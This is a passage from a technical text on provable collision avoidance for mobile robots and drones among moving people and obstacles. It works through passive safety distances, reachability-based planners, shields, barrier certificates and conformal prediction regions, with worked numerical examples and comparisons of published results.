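In *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009), Maček, Vasquez and colleagues settled for a guarantee that a robot can meet, which is that it will be at rest if a collision happens. Fraichard later summed up the reasoning as "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Maček and colleagues call a state *passively safe* if the robot has at least one braking manoeuvre that is collision-free until it has stopped.

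For the robot and the approaching person, passive safety allows a speed of v only if

d ≥ v²/2b + Vv/b

This is the same rule as for the walking person in the first warehouse example. With this robot's better brakes, it requires a gap of 1.0 metre at 1 m/s. The robot is in the safe region at any distance when it is at rest, even if someone is touching it.

This region satisfies P2a, because a robot that brakes from any state in it stops before contact, and a stopped robot counts as safe. To satisfy P3, the safer region must also allow for everything the advanced controller and the person could do in the next 2Δ = 0.2 seconds. At 1 m/s, this requires

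d ≥ 0.58 + V(2Δ + (v + 2aΔ)/b) = 0.58 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.78 metres

The robot needs 0.58 metres to stop before reaching a wall. It spends 0.2 seconds at full throttle and then brakes from 1.2 m/s for 0.6 seconds, so it stops after 0.8 seconds.

| Robot's speed | Safe region, wall | Safe region, person | Safer region, wall | Safer region, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 cm | 0 cm | 3 cm | 48 cm |
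| 0.5 m/s | 6 cm | 44 cm | 24 cm | 107 cm |
| 1 m/s | 25 cm | 100 cm | 58 cm | 178 cm |
| 2 m/s | 100 cm | 250 cm | 163 cm | 358 cm |

The worst case shows how weak a guarantee passive safety is. The gap starts at 1.80 metres, just inside the safer region, and the neural network applies full throttle for 0.2 seconds. This reduces the gap to 1.28 metres and brings the robot's speed to 1.2 m/s. The robot then travels 36 centimetres while braking, and the person walks 90 centimetres towards it, so it stops with 2 centimetres to spare. If the person keeps walking, they bump into it about a hundredth of a second later. The robot has kept its guarantee because it stopped before contact, but the person would hardly notice that it had.

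SOTER's safety theorem still applies with these regions if nobody walks faster than 1.5 m/s, because its proof doesn't use P2b, the requirement that the safe controller bring the robot back to the safer region. But whether P2b holds now depends on what people do. When the robot is at rest, it needs a gap of 48 centimetres before the advanced controller can resume. If someone is standing 40 centimetres in front of it, the advanced controller can't resume until they leave, even if they stand still, because the rule must allow for the possibility that they might move.

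A safe controller that can reverse would need to gain only 8 centimetres. But if the person follows at 1.5 m/s while the robot reverses at 0.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by a metre every second, and the safer region moves away faster than the robot can reverse. At a packing station where people work within half a metre of the robot all day, the robot might be perfectly safe but deliver almost nothing.

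Bouraine and colleagues built a navigation program, PassAvoid, that keeps a robot passively safe when it can't see everything. At each step, the program checks several commands and keeps those that lead to a state from which the robot can still brake safely. The robot can always continue a braking manoeuvre that has already passed this check, much as it can fall back on a stored plan in the Black-Box Simplex architecture.

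The program treats every point on the edge of the robot's view as an obstacle that may move in any direction at top speed. Bouraine and colleagues prove that the program can ignore everything beyond the edge, since a hidden person must cross it before reaching the robot. They tested the program in simulation.

### Distances with computer-checked proofs

The figure of 1.78 metres also follows from a theorem in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, whose condition for fixed obstacles gave the 0.58 metres for the wall. For moving obstacles, they prove that a robot is passively safe if it accelerates only when its distance from every obstacle exceeds

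v²/2b + Vv/b + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here ε is again the longest time between two control decisions. With ε = 0.2 seconds and a speed of 1 m/s, the distance consists of

- 0.25 metres for braking from the current speed (v²/2b),
- 0.75 metres that the person walks during that braking (Vv/b),
- 0.33 metres that the robot travels before its next decision and while braking off the speed it has gained,
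- 0.45 metres that the person walks during the same delay and extra braking.

The proof assumes only that the obstacle has a top speed. The obstacle may change direction instantly, with no limit on how often. The theorem covers any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed, so a robot that can tell a forklift from a pedestrian doesn't have to assume that the pedestrian can move as fast as the forklift.

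Mitsch and colleagues also prove versions for robots with imperfect sensing or braking. If the robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the required distance at 1 m/s rises from 1.78 to 1.88 metres. If the true speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than measured, it rises to 1.94 metres. If the brakes may deliver only 80% of their power on a slippery floor, it rises to 2.10 metres.

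Another version uses the acceleration the controller requested instead of the maximum. If the controller requests coasting at 1 m/s, the robot then needs 1.50 metres instead of 1.78. Unlike SOTER's rule, a monitor that checks each command can use this shorter distance.

A robot could satisfy all these conditions by never leaving its dock, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove results about progress. One result shows that a robot can cross an intersection while another vehicle approaches from the side, assuming that the vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. Without such an assumption, the vehicle could stop in the intersection and block the robot forever. This is the same difficulty as with P2b, and the remedy is another assumption about how others behave.

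### Leaving others room to stop

A passively safe robot may stop in a place where nobody can avoid hitting it. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives onto a railway track because it would have time to stop before a train hit it. If the train is approaching at 30 m/s, the passive safety condition allows the robot to be moving at 1 m/s with only about 15 metres between them. The robot stops in half a second, and the train hits it after it has stopped.

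Maček and colleagues therefore define a stronger guarantee, *passive friendly safety*, which requires that the robot be at rest before any collision and that the other vehicle have had time to stop too. In their version, the robot's braking manoeuvre must stay collision-free for the robot's own braking time plus the longest braking time of any moving obstacle present. They note that this is conservative. For example, a single heavy lorry increases the collision-free time required around every pedestrian.

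Mitsch and colleagues turn the idea into a distance by adding two terms to the condition for passive safety:

V²/2b_o + τV

Here b_o is the obstacle's least braking power and τ is its longest reaction time. The obstacle travels τV before it reacts and V²/2b_o while braking. A train moving at 30 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² and whose driver takes 2 seconds to react needs 60 + 450 = 510 metres. The proof shows that the robot always leaves this much room and that the obstacle can then stop in a straight line, so the robot never forces it to swerve.

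In the warehouse, the obstacle might be someone pushing a loaded trolley at 1.5 m/s who takes a second to react and another second to stop. The extra distance is 2.25 metres, made up of 1.5 metres travelled while reacting and 0.75 metres while stopping.

| Guarantee | Distance needed to accelerate at 1 m/s | Distance needed to set off from rest |
|---|---|---|
| No collision with a fixed obstacle | 0.58 m | 0.03 m |
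| Passive safety | 1.78 m | 0.48 m |
| Passive friendly safety | 4.03 m | 2.73 m |

The robot now stops at least 1.5 seconds before the person with the trolley would reach it, instead of a hundredth of a second. But it can't set off while anyone is within 2.73 metres. Engineers also have to find two more numbers for the guarantee, and reaction times have no firm upper limit. Someone looking at a phone may take 3 seconds to notice a robot, or not notice it at all.

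### Plans that always end in a stop

These distance rules determine when a robot may accelerate, but the robot also has to choose a route between moving obstacles. Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) developed a planner for this, RTD-D (reachability-based trajectory design for dynamic environments), in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*. They call a moving robot *not-at-fault* if it isn't touching any obstacle, and a stationary robot not-at-fault even if an obstacle hits it. This is passive safety with the added judgement that a stationary robot isn't to blame for a collision. They chose this definition because a malicious driver in the next lane of a motorway can always cause a crash.

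RTD-D does most of the computation before the robot sets off:

1. Engineers describe each possible plan k by two numbers, a speed and a measure of how sharply the robot turns. Every plan consists of half a second of driving followed by braking to a stop.
2. They simulate how far the robot strays from such plans and compute a forward reachable set for all of them at once. The result is a function w(t, x, k) that is at least 1 wherever the robot could be at time t if it follows plan k.
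3. While driving, the robot predicts every half second which areas the obstacles may occupy at each moment of the next plan. It rules out a plan if w is 1 or more at any point and time where an obstacle might be.
4. The robot picks the remaining plan that brings it closest to its next waypoint. If it can't find one in half a second, it finishes the previous plan, which ends in a stop.

The robot can't check infinitely many points and times, so it enlarges the obstacles a little and checks a sample. For a rectangular robot, a margin of 0.1 metres allows the points along an obstacle's edge to be 0.2 metres apart, because a right-angled corner can poke at most 0.1 metres deep between two such points. Another 0.1 metres covers the time between checks. To touch and separate again between two checks, the robot and the obstacle would have to move more than 0.2 metres relative to each other. If they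 can approach each other at up to 2.5 m/s, one check per 0.08 seconds of the plan is enough.

The robot also has to see far enough. A prediction made now has to cover a plan that starts half a second later, so the sensors must reach at least

(t_f + t_plan) × v_rel + 2e

where t_f is the length of a plan including the stop, t_plan the planning time, v_rel the highest speed at which robot and obstacle can approach each other, and e the error in the robot's predicted position. With a plan of 1.5 seconds, half a second of planning, 2.5 m/s and an error of 0.1 metres, the robot needs to see 5.2 metres ahead.

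Vaskov and colleagues simulated two robots, a Segway and a small electric vehicle, in 1,000 runs each, with one to ten boxes moving along random paths. They compared RTD-D with a state lattice planner, which searches a network of ready-made paths and checks them for collisions. The speeds in the table are averages over the runs in which both planners reached the goal.

| Robot | Planner | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal | Average speed |
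|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | RTD-D | 0% | 100% | 1.17 m/s |
| Segway | State lattice | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.37 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | RTD-D | 0% | 90.7% | 2.18 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | State lattice | 17.2% | 77.3% | 2.87 m/s |

RTD-D was slower, by about 15% for the Segway and 24% for the electric vehicle, which sometimes got trapped because it couldn't reverse. The lattice planner's collision rates depend partly on how the team tuned it. They widened its margins around obstacles only until it collided in fewer than 10% of runs for the Segway and 20% for the vehicle, so wider margins might have meant fewer collisions and slower driving. The table also leaves out collisions that happened while the robot was standing still, and the boxes did not react to the robot.

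In the physical tests, the Segway drove indoors at up to 1.5 m/s and the electric vehicle drove outdoors at up to 3 m/s. All the moving obstacles were virtual, so the robots had perfect information about them. The theorem requires every prediction to contain the obstacle's true position at every moment, and the team leaves making such predictions to other researchers. The guarantee is therefore as strong as the distance rules only if the predictions cover every movement a person could make at top speed.

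### When stopping is the wrong response

Passive safety treats stopping as harmless, which is usually true in a warehouse aisle, but stopping on a road can cause an accident. Mitsch and colleagues point out that their own condition for passive safety makes a robot brake when an obstacle is close behind it, even if driving on would increase the distance. A car that brakes hard because another car is tailgating it makes a collision more likely.

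For such cases they define *passive orientation safety*, under which the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see and for staying within the area it can see. A robot that sees only to the front can then drive on when someone is close behind, but it may not turn so sharply that it leaves its field of view before it could stop. At 1 m/s, stopping takes up to 0.58 metres, so a robot with a 90-degree field of view needs a turning radius of at least 0.37 metres. This definition suits roads with lanes, where drivers expect to keep their distance from the vehicle in front. It is less suitable for a crowd, where the people behind the robot have not agreed to keep their distance.

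Some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft, can't stop while operating. An aircraft's fallback might be to circle, as Bouraine and colleagues mention, but it can still hit something at full speed while circling. It therefore can't offer even the minimum guarantee that it will be at rest if a collision occurs.

Engineers could also mark places such as railway crossings and fire exits where the robot must never stop. The robot could then enter a crossing only if it was certain to reach the other side. It could never be certain if someone might step into its way on the far side, because it would then have to stop on the track or run into the person. The rule therefore needs either something that keeps the far side clear, such as a gate, or an assumption that people will move.

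### Who carries the remaining risk

Under passive safety, people have to avoid the stopped robot. Fraichard examined the collision avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems. None of the methods could guarantee safety among moving people. Two of them, for example, treated a walking person as stationary. Fraichard suggests, as a provocation, that people avoided the robots, and that the robots might have collided with a crowd of blind people.

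This is a serious objection to using a good record in public places as evidence of safety. It also shows that the risk of a passively safe robot would fall on people who can't see it, can't stop quickly or are carrying a box that blocks their view. Passive friendly safety helps those who need more time or distance to stop, but not those who never notice the robot.

Passive safety has the advantage of needing only a top speed for the obstacles, and it holds even when the robot can see very little. Bouraine and colleagues prove that if everything that moves is passively safe, no collisions happen. In a warehouse without people, a manager could enforce this by running the same software on every vehicle. Pedestrians aren't guaranteed to be passively safe, although most of them avoid large stationary objects in their way.

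Stronger safety guarantees can make a robot impractical in a crowd. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) reports that the set of inevitable collision states often becomes so large in crowds that the robot stops and waits too much. The paper instead estimates the probability of a collision, accounting for the fact that people may react to the robot. This lets the robot move more freely, but someone has to decide what probability is acceptable to the people around it.

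None of these definitions accounts for the severity of injuries. A robot that nudges a shoe at 5 cm/s violates passive safety, but one that stops abruptly in a cycle lane and is hit by a cyclist at 6 m/s does not. Counting only at-fault collisions, as in the RTD-D experiments, would exclude the cyclist's collision from the results. Tests among moving people should therefore also record collisions with the stopped robot, including the other party's speed and how long the robot had been stopped.

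## Computing safe regions among moving obstacles

The distance rule for passive safety needs only a top speed, but it does not account for the direction in which a person is walking. At 1 m/s, the robot with the good brakes must keep 1.78 metres from a person whether that person is walking towards it or away from it. In a busy hall, the robot therefore brakes for many people who are walking away.

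Designers can use smaller safety margins if they assume more about how obstacles move. Some methods assume limits on an obstacle's acceleration as well as its speed, or compute how far it could travel by each moment of the robot's plan. Dynamic shielding combines precomputed results. Barrier functions assign a score to every state, and newer versions also account for obstacle positions in the score. Conformal prediction uses the errors of past forecasts to set the size of a region.

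### Speed limits and blind spots

A speed limit protects people only if the robot can tell where they are now. In 2017, Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, studied a small robot with eight distance sensors, each covering a cone of 5 degrees. The gaps between the cones are 40 degrees wide, so the robot sees only a ninth of its surroundings. Every 0.1 seconds, its decision module goes through four steps:

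1. Find everywhere the robot could be by the next check, under any commands.
2. Enlarge this area by the robot's braking distance and by the distance an obstacle could cover in the meantime.
3. Find everywhere an obstacle could be, given the sensor readings and the gaps.
4. Brake if the two areas overlap.

In the simplest version, the area from step 2 is a disc. With the team's figures, its radius is 8 centimetres for fixed obstacles, 17 for passive safety and 20 for passive friendly safety. These radii are small partly because the simulated robot brakes at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. At a more realistic 5 m/s², passive safety would require a radius of 30 centimetres. The assumed reaction time of 0.02 seconds is also more realistic for another robot than for a person.

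Step 3 assumes that obstacles have long straight edges and no very sharp corners, so a corner that pokes into a gap between sensor cones soon widens enough to enter them. Suppose two neighbouring sensors detect nothing within 80 centimetres, all edges are at least that long, and all corners measure at least 70 degrees. A hidden corner must then be at least 24 centimetres away, which is outside all three of the team's discs. A 40-degree corner, however, fits entirely into the gap, so it could reach the robot without entering either cone.

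Shelves and pallets meet this condition, but people don't, because at 30 centimetres from the robot a gap is about 20 centimetres wide, which is enough to hide a leg. A correct upper bound on walking speed would therefore not be enough to protect pedestrians from this robot.

### Where a walking person can be

If the only limit is a top speed of 2 m/s, a person could be anywhere within 2 metres of their present position after one second. But someone walking briskly can't reverse instantly, so *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues) also limits acceleration, to 0.6 m/s². After one second, a person walking at 1.5 m/s must then be within 0.3 metres of the point 1.5 metres ahead. Measurement errors of 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in velocity raise this radius to about 0.5 metres. The possible area is then less than 1 square metre, compared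 with about 14 under the speed limit alone with the same position error.

The acceleration limit becomes too loose over longer periods. After five seconds, it would allow the same person to move at 4.5 m/s. The software therefore computes one reachable set for each limit and keeps only the overlap.

The robot carries out a command only if its reachable set stays clear of every pedestrian's reachable set until the robot has braked to a stop. Otherwise, as in the Black-Box Simplex architecture, it continues the last plan that passed this check. The shape of a pedestrian's set depends only on their velocity, so the sets could be computed in advance and stored in a 14-megabyte table.

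In simulation, the robot had to cross a walkway with either 25 or 60 people on it. The table shows its average speed in metres per second over ten runs per setting. The safety field, which follows an industrial standard, is a fixed zone around the robot. The robot slows down or stops when a person is inside this zone.

| People and their direction | Top speed in any direction | Safety field | Speed and acceleration limits |
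|---|---|---|---|
| 25, same way as the robot | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 25, crossing | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 25, oncoming | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 60, same way as the robot | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 60, crossing | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 60, oncoming | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The robot reached its goal in every run and never touched anyone while moving. The acceleration limit helped most in a dense crowd moving in the same direction as the robot, where the robot could follow the people ahead. The robot still moved slowly against an oncoming crowd, because those people could still reach it even under the limit. A real crowd would be harder, because the simulator supplied everyone's position and velocity and the simulated people tried to avoid the robot.

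Liu and colleagues also checked their limits against video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. The pedestrians stayed inside the computed sets in 98.8% of 20,084 test cases. In 229 of the 241 failures the person moved faster than 2 m/s, and in the other 12 they changed direction too quickly. The team concludes that the model suits places where people only walk and don't turn abruptly, such as production plants.

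The acceleration limit is the less reliable of the two assumptions. The team chose it from the same video, so the test is little evidence that it holds elsewhere. The limit also excludes ordinary behaviour such as stopping suddenly. A person who stops from 1.5 m/s within half a second covers less than 0.4 metres, but the model predicts that they will be at least 1 metre ahead after one second, even with measurement errors included. Someone who suddenly notices the robot may stop this way, and a robot following closely would not have allowed for it.

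### A separate margin for each part of a flight

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) plans drone flights without assuming any limit on the obstacles' acceleration. It divides each planned flight into pieces and, for each piece, enlarges every obstacle only by the distance the obstacle could travel before that piece ends. This leaves more space for the drone than enlarging obstacles by the distance they could travel during the whole flight.

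Suppose a plan has five pieces of 0.4 seconds each and obstacles move at no more than 0.6 m/s. The software enlarges an obstacle by 0.24 metres for the first piece, 0.48 for the second, and so on up to 1.2 metres for the fifth. A planner that ignores timing would use 1.2 metres for every piece. In the physical flights, the software also added 0.3 metres for position errors and the drone's own size on top of that. It treats unseen space as occupied and assumes something could emerge from it at top speed.

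For each piece of the flight path, the software finds convex regions free of the enlarged obstacles, and an optimizer fits the path into them. Each piece is a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that stays within the smallest convex shape containing its four control points. If those points lie in a convex free region, so does the whole curve, so the guarantee covers every instant. Many planners check only separate moments, and a drone flying at 5 m/s travels half a metre between checks 0.1 seconds apart.

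The theorem rules out collisions until the end of the current plan under these conditions:

- No obstacle exceeds its speed limit.
- The estimated positions are accurate to within a known error.
- The software doesn't underestimate the size of any obstacle.
- The drone follows its plan, apart from errors that the position margin can absorb.
- Any moving obstacle that the software isn't tracking is still in unseen space.

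Each plan ends with the drone hovering, and an obstacle may reach it after that, so the drone depends on finding a new plan in time. Replanning took 18 to 36 milliseconds on the physical drone.

In simulation, every flight through forests and among moving obstacles succeeded when the planner had the obstacles' exact positions. When the simulated drone had to detect the obstacles itself, it sometimes collided with them, mostly because it detected an obstacle too late. The physical drone completed all its test flights safely, six among fixed obstacles and twelve among moving ones.

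In one physical flight, the software began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before its closest approach. The margins it added for that obstacle left little free space, and 78% of replanning attempts failed over the next 2.5 seconds, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. Size estimates can also fail, because a sensor that detects only the end of a long trolley can't measure the trolley's length. A better speed limit would not solve these problems, because they come from limits on what the drone can detect.

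### Combining answers prepared in advance

A robot can save time during its mission by preparing for every obstacle it might meet. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that discovers fixed obstacles as it drives. On the paper's coarsest grid, the robot's field of view has 400 cells, any of which may be occupied, so there are 2^400 possible arrangements, far too many to prepare for one by one.

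The team instead computes one shield for each cell. For every position and heading, the shield lists all commands that let the robot avoid that cell forever, even under the worst disturbance. When the sensors detect obstacles, the software combines the shields for the occupied cells in two steps:

1. It keeps only the commands that all these shields permit.
2. It removes dead ends. If a state has no permitted command left, the software forbids every command that might lead there. This can leave other states without commands, so it repeats the step until nothing changes.

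The second step is needed because separate shields can conflict. In the example of the car between a stopped lorry and a cyclist, the shield for the lorry would permit swerving and the shield for the cyclist would permit braking, but no command would satisfy both. The software removes that state and steers the car away from it earlier. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result matches a shield computed from scratch for the whole arrangement.

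Preparing the shields took minutes. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the robot's time step is only 0.1 seconds, and at top speed the robot crosses four cells of the coarsest grid per second, so in many cases it would have to wait for its shield.

The guarantee also requires that obstacles don't move. Like the method Bajcsy teaches, the shield treats unseen space as occupied, so new observations can only enlarge the safe region. This no longer holds if a person walks into a cell that was free a moment ago. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles for future work. Marking every cell a person might ever enter as occupied would soon leave no free space in view, so an extension would probably need a weaker guarantee than avoiding collisions forever, such as passive safety.

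### Barriers that bound a probability

If engineers know the path of a moving obstacle, such as an automated trolley on a fixed route, they can calculate how likely a robot is to avoid it. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, do this for robots subject to random disturbances. They search for a function B(x, i) that gives each state x a score when i steps remain. The score must meet four conditions:

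- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 wherever the robot would be in collision or outside its permitted area.
- It is at most α at the start.
- Its expected value after the next step exceeds its present value by at most βᵢ.

The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least

1 − (α + β₁ + … + β_H)

The proof works backwards from the last step. With no steps remaining, the score is at least 1 in every unsafe state and at least 0 elsewhere, so it can't be lower than the probability of failure. Each earlier step weakens this bound by at most βᵢ. (The printed conditions also use i for the time at which the obstacle occupies a place. Since i counts the steps remaining, the position that matters is the one at step H − i.)

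Letting the score change over time helps when the danger is brief. Suppose a robot needs ten steps to cross the trolley's route. The initial score is 0.01, and the expected score may rise by 0.01 in each of the two steps when the trolley passes and by 0.001 in each of the others. The robot is then at least 96.2% likely to be safe. A single limit for all ten steps would have to be 0.01, which would lower the bound to 89%.

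The team searches for such a function only among polynomials and requires certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is always positive. These restrictions make the search a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve reliably. In the team's tests, the time-varying functions gave tighter bounds than earlier methods.

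*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that conditions of this kind give a lower bound on the true probability of safety, which may be much higher, so a low bound doesn't mean the robot is in danger. A more complicated polynomial may give a better bound. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for certain systems in continuous time, a suitable polynomial exists whenever the system meets its safety requirement with some margin.

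The assumption that an obstacle's present position exactly determines its next one is very strong. Mazouz and colleagues also describe a version that includes the obstacles' positions in the state and lets the obstacles move at random. Engineers must then know the probabilities of those movements, and each obstacle adds variables to the problem. Both versions are better suited to obstacles that are machines than to pedestrians.

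### Learned barriers for any number of people

The number of people near a robot changes, so a function trained for exactly three people is of little use. Derajić trains a neural network to evaluate one robot and one person, applies it to each person in range, and combines the results. The network's input is the pair's relative position and motion, so it works anywhere in the building.

For each pair, the barrier is

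h = (distance between centres − R) − r

In the *residual form* described earlier, the network supplies only r, a non-negative correction for motion. R is the distance at which the robot and the obstacle would touch, plus a margin. Suppose R is 0.8 metres and a person 2 metres away is walking straight at the robot. The bracketed term is then 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 metres. If the robot needs 1.5 metres to get out of the way, the correct value of h is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the state is unsafe.

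If the network outputs a correction of 1.0 instead of 1.5, h is 0.2 and the robot keeps driving. Only states where the two are less than 0.8 metres apart are certain to count as unsafe, whatever the network's error.

The training values come from a Hamilton-Jacobi computation in which the person makes the worst possible turns. For one robot, the computation took about ten seconds and training took about five and a half minutes. Derajić's earlier method, which evaluated whole scenes at once, took about 20 hours to compute values for 40,000 scenes and another 15 hours to train.

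The software combines the barriers for m people with a smooth version of the minimum:

h = −(1/β) · ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βhₘ))

With β = 4 and two people whose barrier values are 0.5 and 0.6, the smooth minimum is 0.37. For m people, it is always at or below the true minimum, by at most (ln m)/β, which is 0.17 for two people and 0.68 for fifteen. The robot therefore becomes more cautious in a crowd. The smooth formula also avoids sudden changes in steering when a different person becomes the most dangerous one.

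A safety filter then chooses the command closest to the original that keeps h from falling too fast. In the ground-robot tests, the limit was four times h per second, so h could fall at 2 per second when it was 0.5 but only 0.4 per second when it was 0.1. The calculation includes the people's measured movement as well as the robot's.

A newly detected person always lowers the combined value h. If h is 0.1 before someone comes into view, that person's own barrier value must be at least 0.28 to keep h from becoming negative. Derajić recommends checking h at every update and having a response ready in case it is negative.

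In simulation, a ground robot crossed areas full of people who made no effort to avoid it. The robot could not drive slower than 0.25 m/s, so passive safety, which relies on stopping, was not an option. It reached its goal without a collision in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best of the four other planners succeeded in 64% of runs with 15 pedestrians. A simulated quadrotor succeeded in every run with 5 pedestrians and in about 91% with 20.

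A failure rate of 18% shows how much the residual form leaves open. Derajić suggests several possible causes, which the experiments don't separate:

- *Several people may block every way out together.* The formula combines barriers that each consider one person, and unlike dynamic shielding it has no step that removes conflicts between them.
- *People may turn faster than the model allows.* The limit is 0.35 radians per second, at which a quarter turn takes four and a half seconds. Most people can do that in one step.
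- *The robot may detect people too late.* It detects them within 3.3 metres, which leaves about a second before contact if both are moving towards each other at top speed.

If no available command satisfies the filter's condition, the software relaxes the condition. On a physical delivery robot, h briefly became negative during an encounter with pedestrians, but the margin in R prevented a collision.

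### Regions sized by past forecast errors

Most people walk more predictably than a worst-case bound assumes. Conformal prediction, which set the safety margin for the four-legged robot's value function, can use this predictability when sizing a region around each person's forecast position. The forecast can come from any method, even the simple assumption that everyone keeps their current speed and direction.

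Suppose engineers have recorded 19 people and compared each person's position after one second with the forecast. The errors in centimetres, in order of size, are:

5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 30, 33, 38, 45, 60, 110

The circle must contain the next person with a probability of at least 90%. With n recorded errors sorted from smallest to largest and an accepted miss rate of δ, the radius is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), with the position rounded up to a whole number. Here n = 19 and δ = 0.1, so the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error gives a radius of 60 centimetres. If the next person comes from the same conditions, the chance that their error exceeds this radius is at most 2 in 20.

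For a 95% guarantee, the engineers need the 19th error, which is 110 centimetres. For 99%, they would need the 20th, which doesn't exist, so no finite circle has that guarantee. To get a finite circle at 99%, they would have to record at least 99 people.

A plan has to avoid several people at several moments, and the risks add up. With five people and a 90% circle around each, the probability that all five circles are correct may be as low as 50%. To keep that probability at 90% or higher, engineers can use 98% circles, which require at least 49 recordings. For a plan that covers several moments, they can set a single radius from the largest error in each recorded walk. The guarantee then covers the whole walk, but the circle is larger than necessary early in the walk.

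Kondo and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Stamouli and colleagues that plans robot motion with conformal prediction and gives a probabilistic guarantee at separate moments of the plan. To keep a valid plan available, the method assumes a fixed end time, so each plan is shorter than the last, which suits a single crossing better than a day of deliveries.

The main difficulty is that people react to robots. Suppose the robot kept 3 metres away from everyone while the engineers made their recordings. A new planner that uses circles of 60 centimetres then drives the robot past people at 1 metre, and many of them step aside by 80 centimetres. The forecasts are now wrong more often than in the recordings, so the 90% figure no longer applies. Recordings made with the new planner would give larger circles, but these would change the robot's route and therefore people's reactions again.

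Engineers can limit this effect by changing the planner in small steps and recording new data after each one. The robot can also enlarge its circles after every miss and shrink them slowly when the forecasts are correct. This can hold the long-run share of misses near a target, but it gives no guarantee for any particular encounter. Worst-case sets don't have this problem because they still contain a person who jumps aside in response to the robot, as long as that person stays within the limits on speed and acceleration.

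### Comparing the methods

The times in the table come from different robots, computers and tasks, so they don't show which method is fastest.

| Method | Assumption about others | Guarantee | Computing time | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Nobody exceeds limits on speed, or on speed and acceleration | No collision until the robot stops or its plan ends | 18–36 milliseconds per new plan for Kondo and colleagues; a stored table for Liu and colleagues | Grows with the time the robot looks ahead |
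| Dynamic shields | Obstacles stay where they are | No collision at any time, within the model | Minutes in advance, then up to a few seconds per step | Everything out of view counts as occupied |
| Barrier certificates | Obstacles follow a known path, or move at random with known probabilities | A minimum probability of safety over a fixed number of steps | An optimization in advance | The bound may be far below the true probability |
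| Learned pairwise barriers | People keep to limits on speed and turning | Overlap with a detected person never counts as safe | About six minutes in advance, then 250 decisions per second | Grows with the number of people nearby |
| Conformal regions | Future forecast errors resemble recorded ones | Each region is correct with a chosen probability | Sorting a list of errors in advance | Depends on the forecasts and the number of recordings |

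A robot can also combine methods, because an assumption that is too cautious over several seconds may be acceptable over half a second. The robot with the good brakes stops from 1 m/s in half a second, during which a person walking at up to 1.5 m/s covers at most 0.75 metres. In four seconds the person could cover 6 metres, which is too much to plan around in most buildings. The robot could therefore use conformal forecasts to choose its route for the next few seconds, but carry out a command only if it could still brake in time for anyone walking at up to 1.5 m/s. If a forecast is wrong, the robot loses time by braking more often, but it remains passively safe.

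## When to return control to the advanced controller

A robot that brakes whenever a forecast fails must also decide when to stop braking. The safe region determines when the safe controller must take over, and the safer region determines when it may return control to the advanced controller. If engineers derive the condition for returning control directly from the condition for taking over, the robot can switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

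### One boundary for both decisions

This can happen with the regions in SOTER's drone study. Desai and colleagues set φ_safer to R(φ_safe, 2Δ), the states from which no commands can take the drone out of φ_safe within 2Δ. The safe controller takes over as soon as some commands could take the drone out of φ_safe within that time. Both decisions therefore use the same boundary, and only the period Δ, 150 milliseconds in the paper's sample code, separates one handover from the next.

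Desai and colleagues point out that condition P3 prevents an immediate switch back to the safe controller, but only for one period, so the system may switch back at the next check.

For example, suppose the robot facing a wall has a neural network that always commands full throttle, perhaps because the robot's goal is on the other side of the wall, and that each controller acts as soon as it takes over. The table lists the start and every handover in the first second.

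| Time | Gap to the wall | Speed | Gap required for the safer region | Now in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 60 cm | 1.0 m/s | 58 cm | Network |
| 0.1 s | 49.5 cm | 1.1 m/s | 66 cm | Safe controller |
| 0.4 s | 25.5 cm | 0.5 m/s | 24 cm | Network |
| 0.5 s | 20 cm | 0.6 m/s | 30 cm | Safe controller |
| 0.7 s | 12 cm | 0.2 m/s | 10 cm | Network |
| 0.8 s | 9.5 cm | 0.3 m/s | 14 cm | Safe controller |
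| 0.9 s | 7.5 cm | 0.1 m/s | 6 cm | Network |
| 1.0 s | 6 cm | 0.2 m/s | 10 cm | Safe controller |

In 1.6 seconds, control switches between the advanced and safe controllers 13 times. The robot then stops just under 3 centimetres from the wall, the safe controller backs it up until it is 5 centimetres away, and the cycle starts again.

SOTER's theorem holds throughout, so the robot never hits the wall in the model, but a real robot switching this rapidly would jerk and wear out its motors. Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Each handover is another chance for the safe controller to start too late, which is how all 34 crashes in the drone's long test happened.

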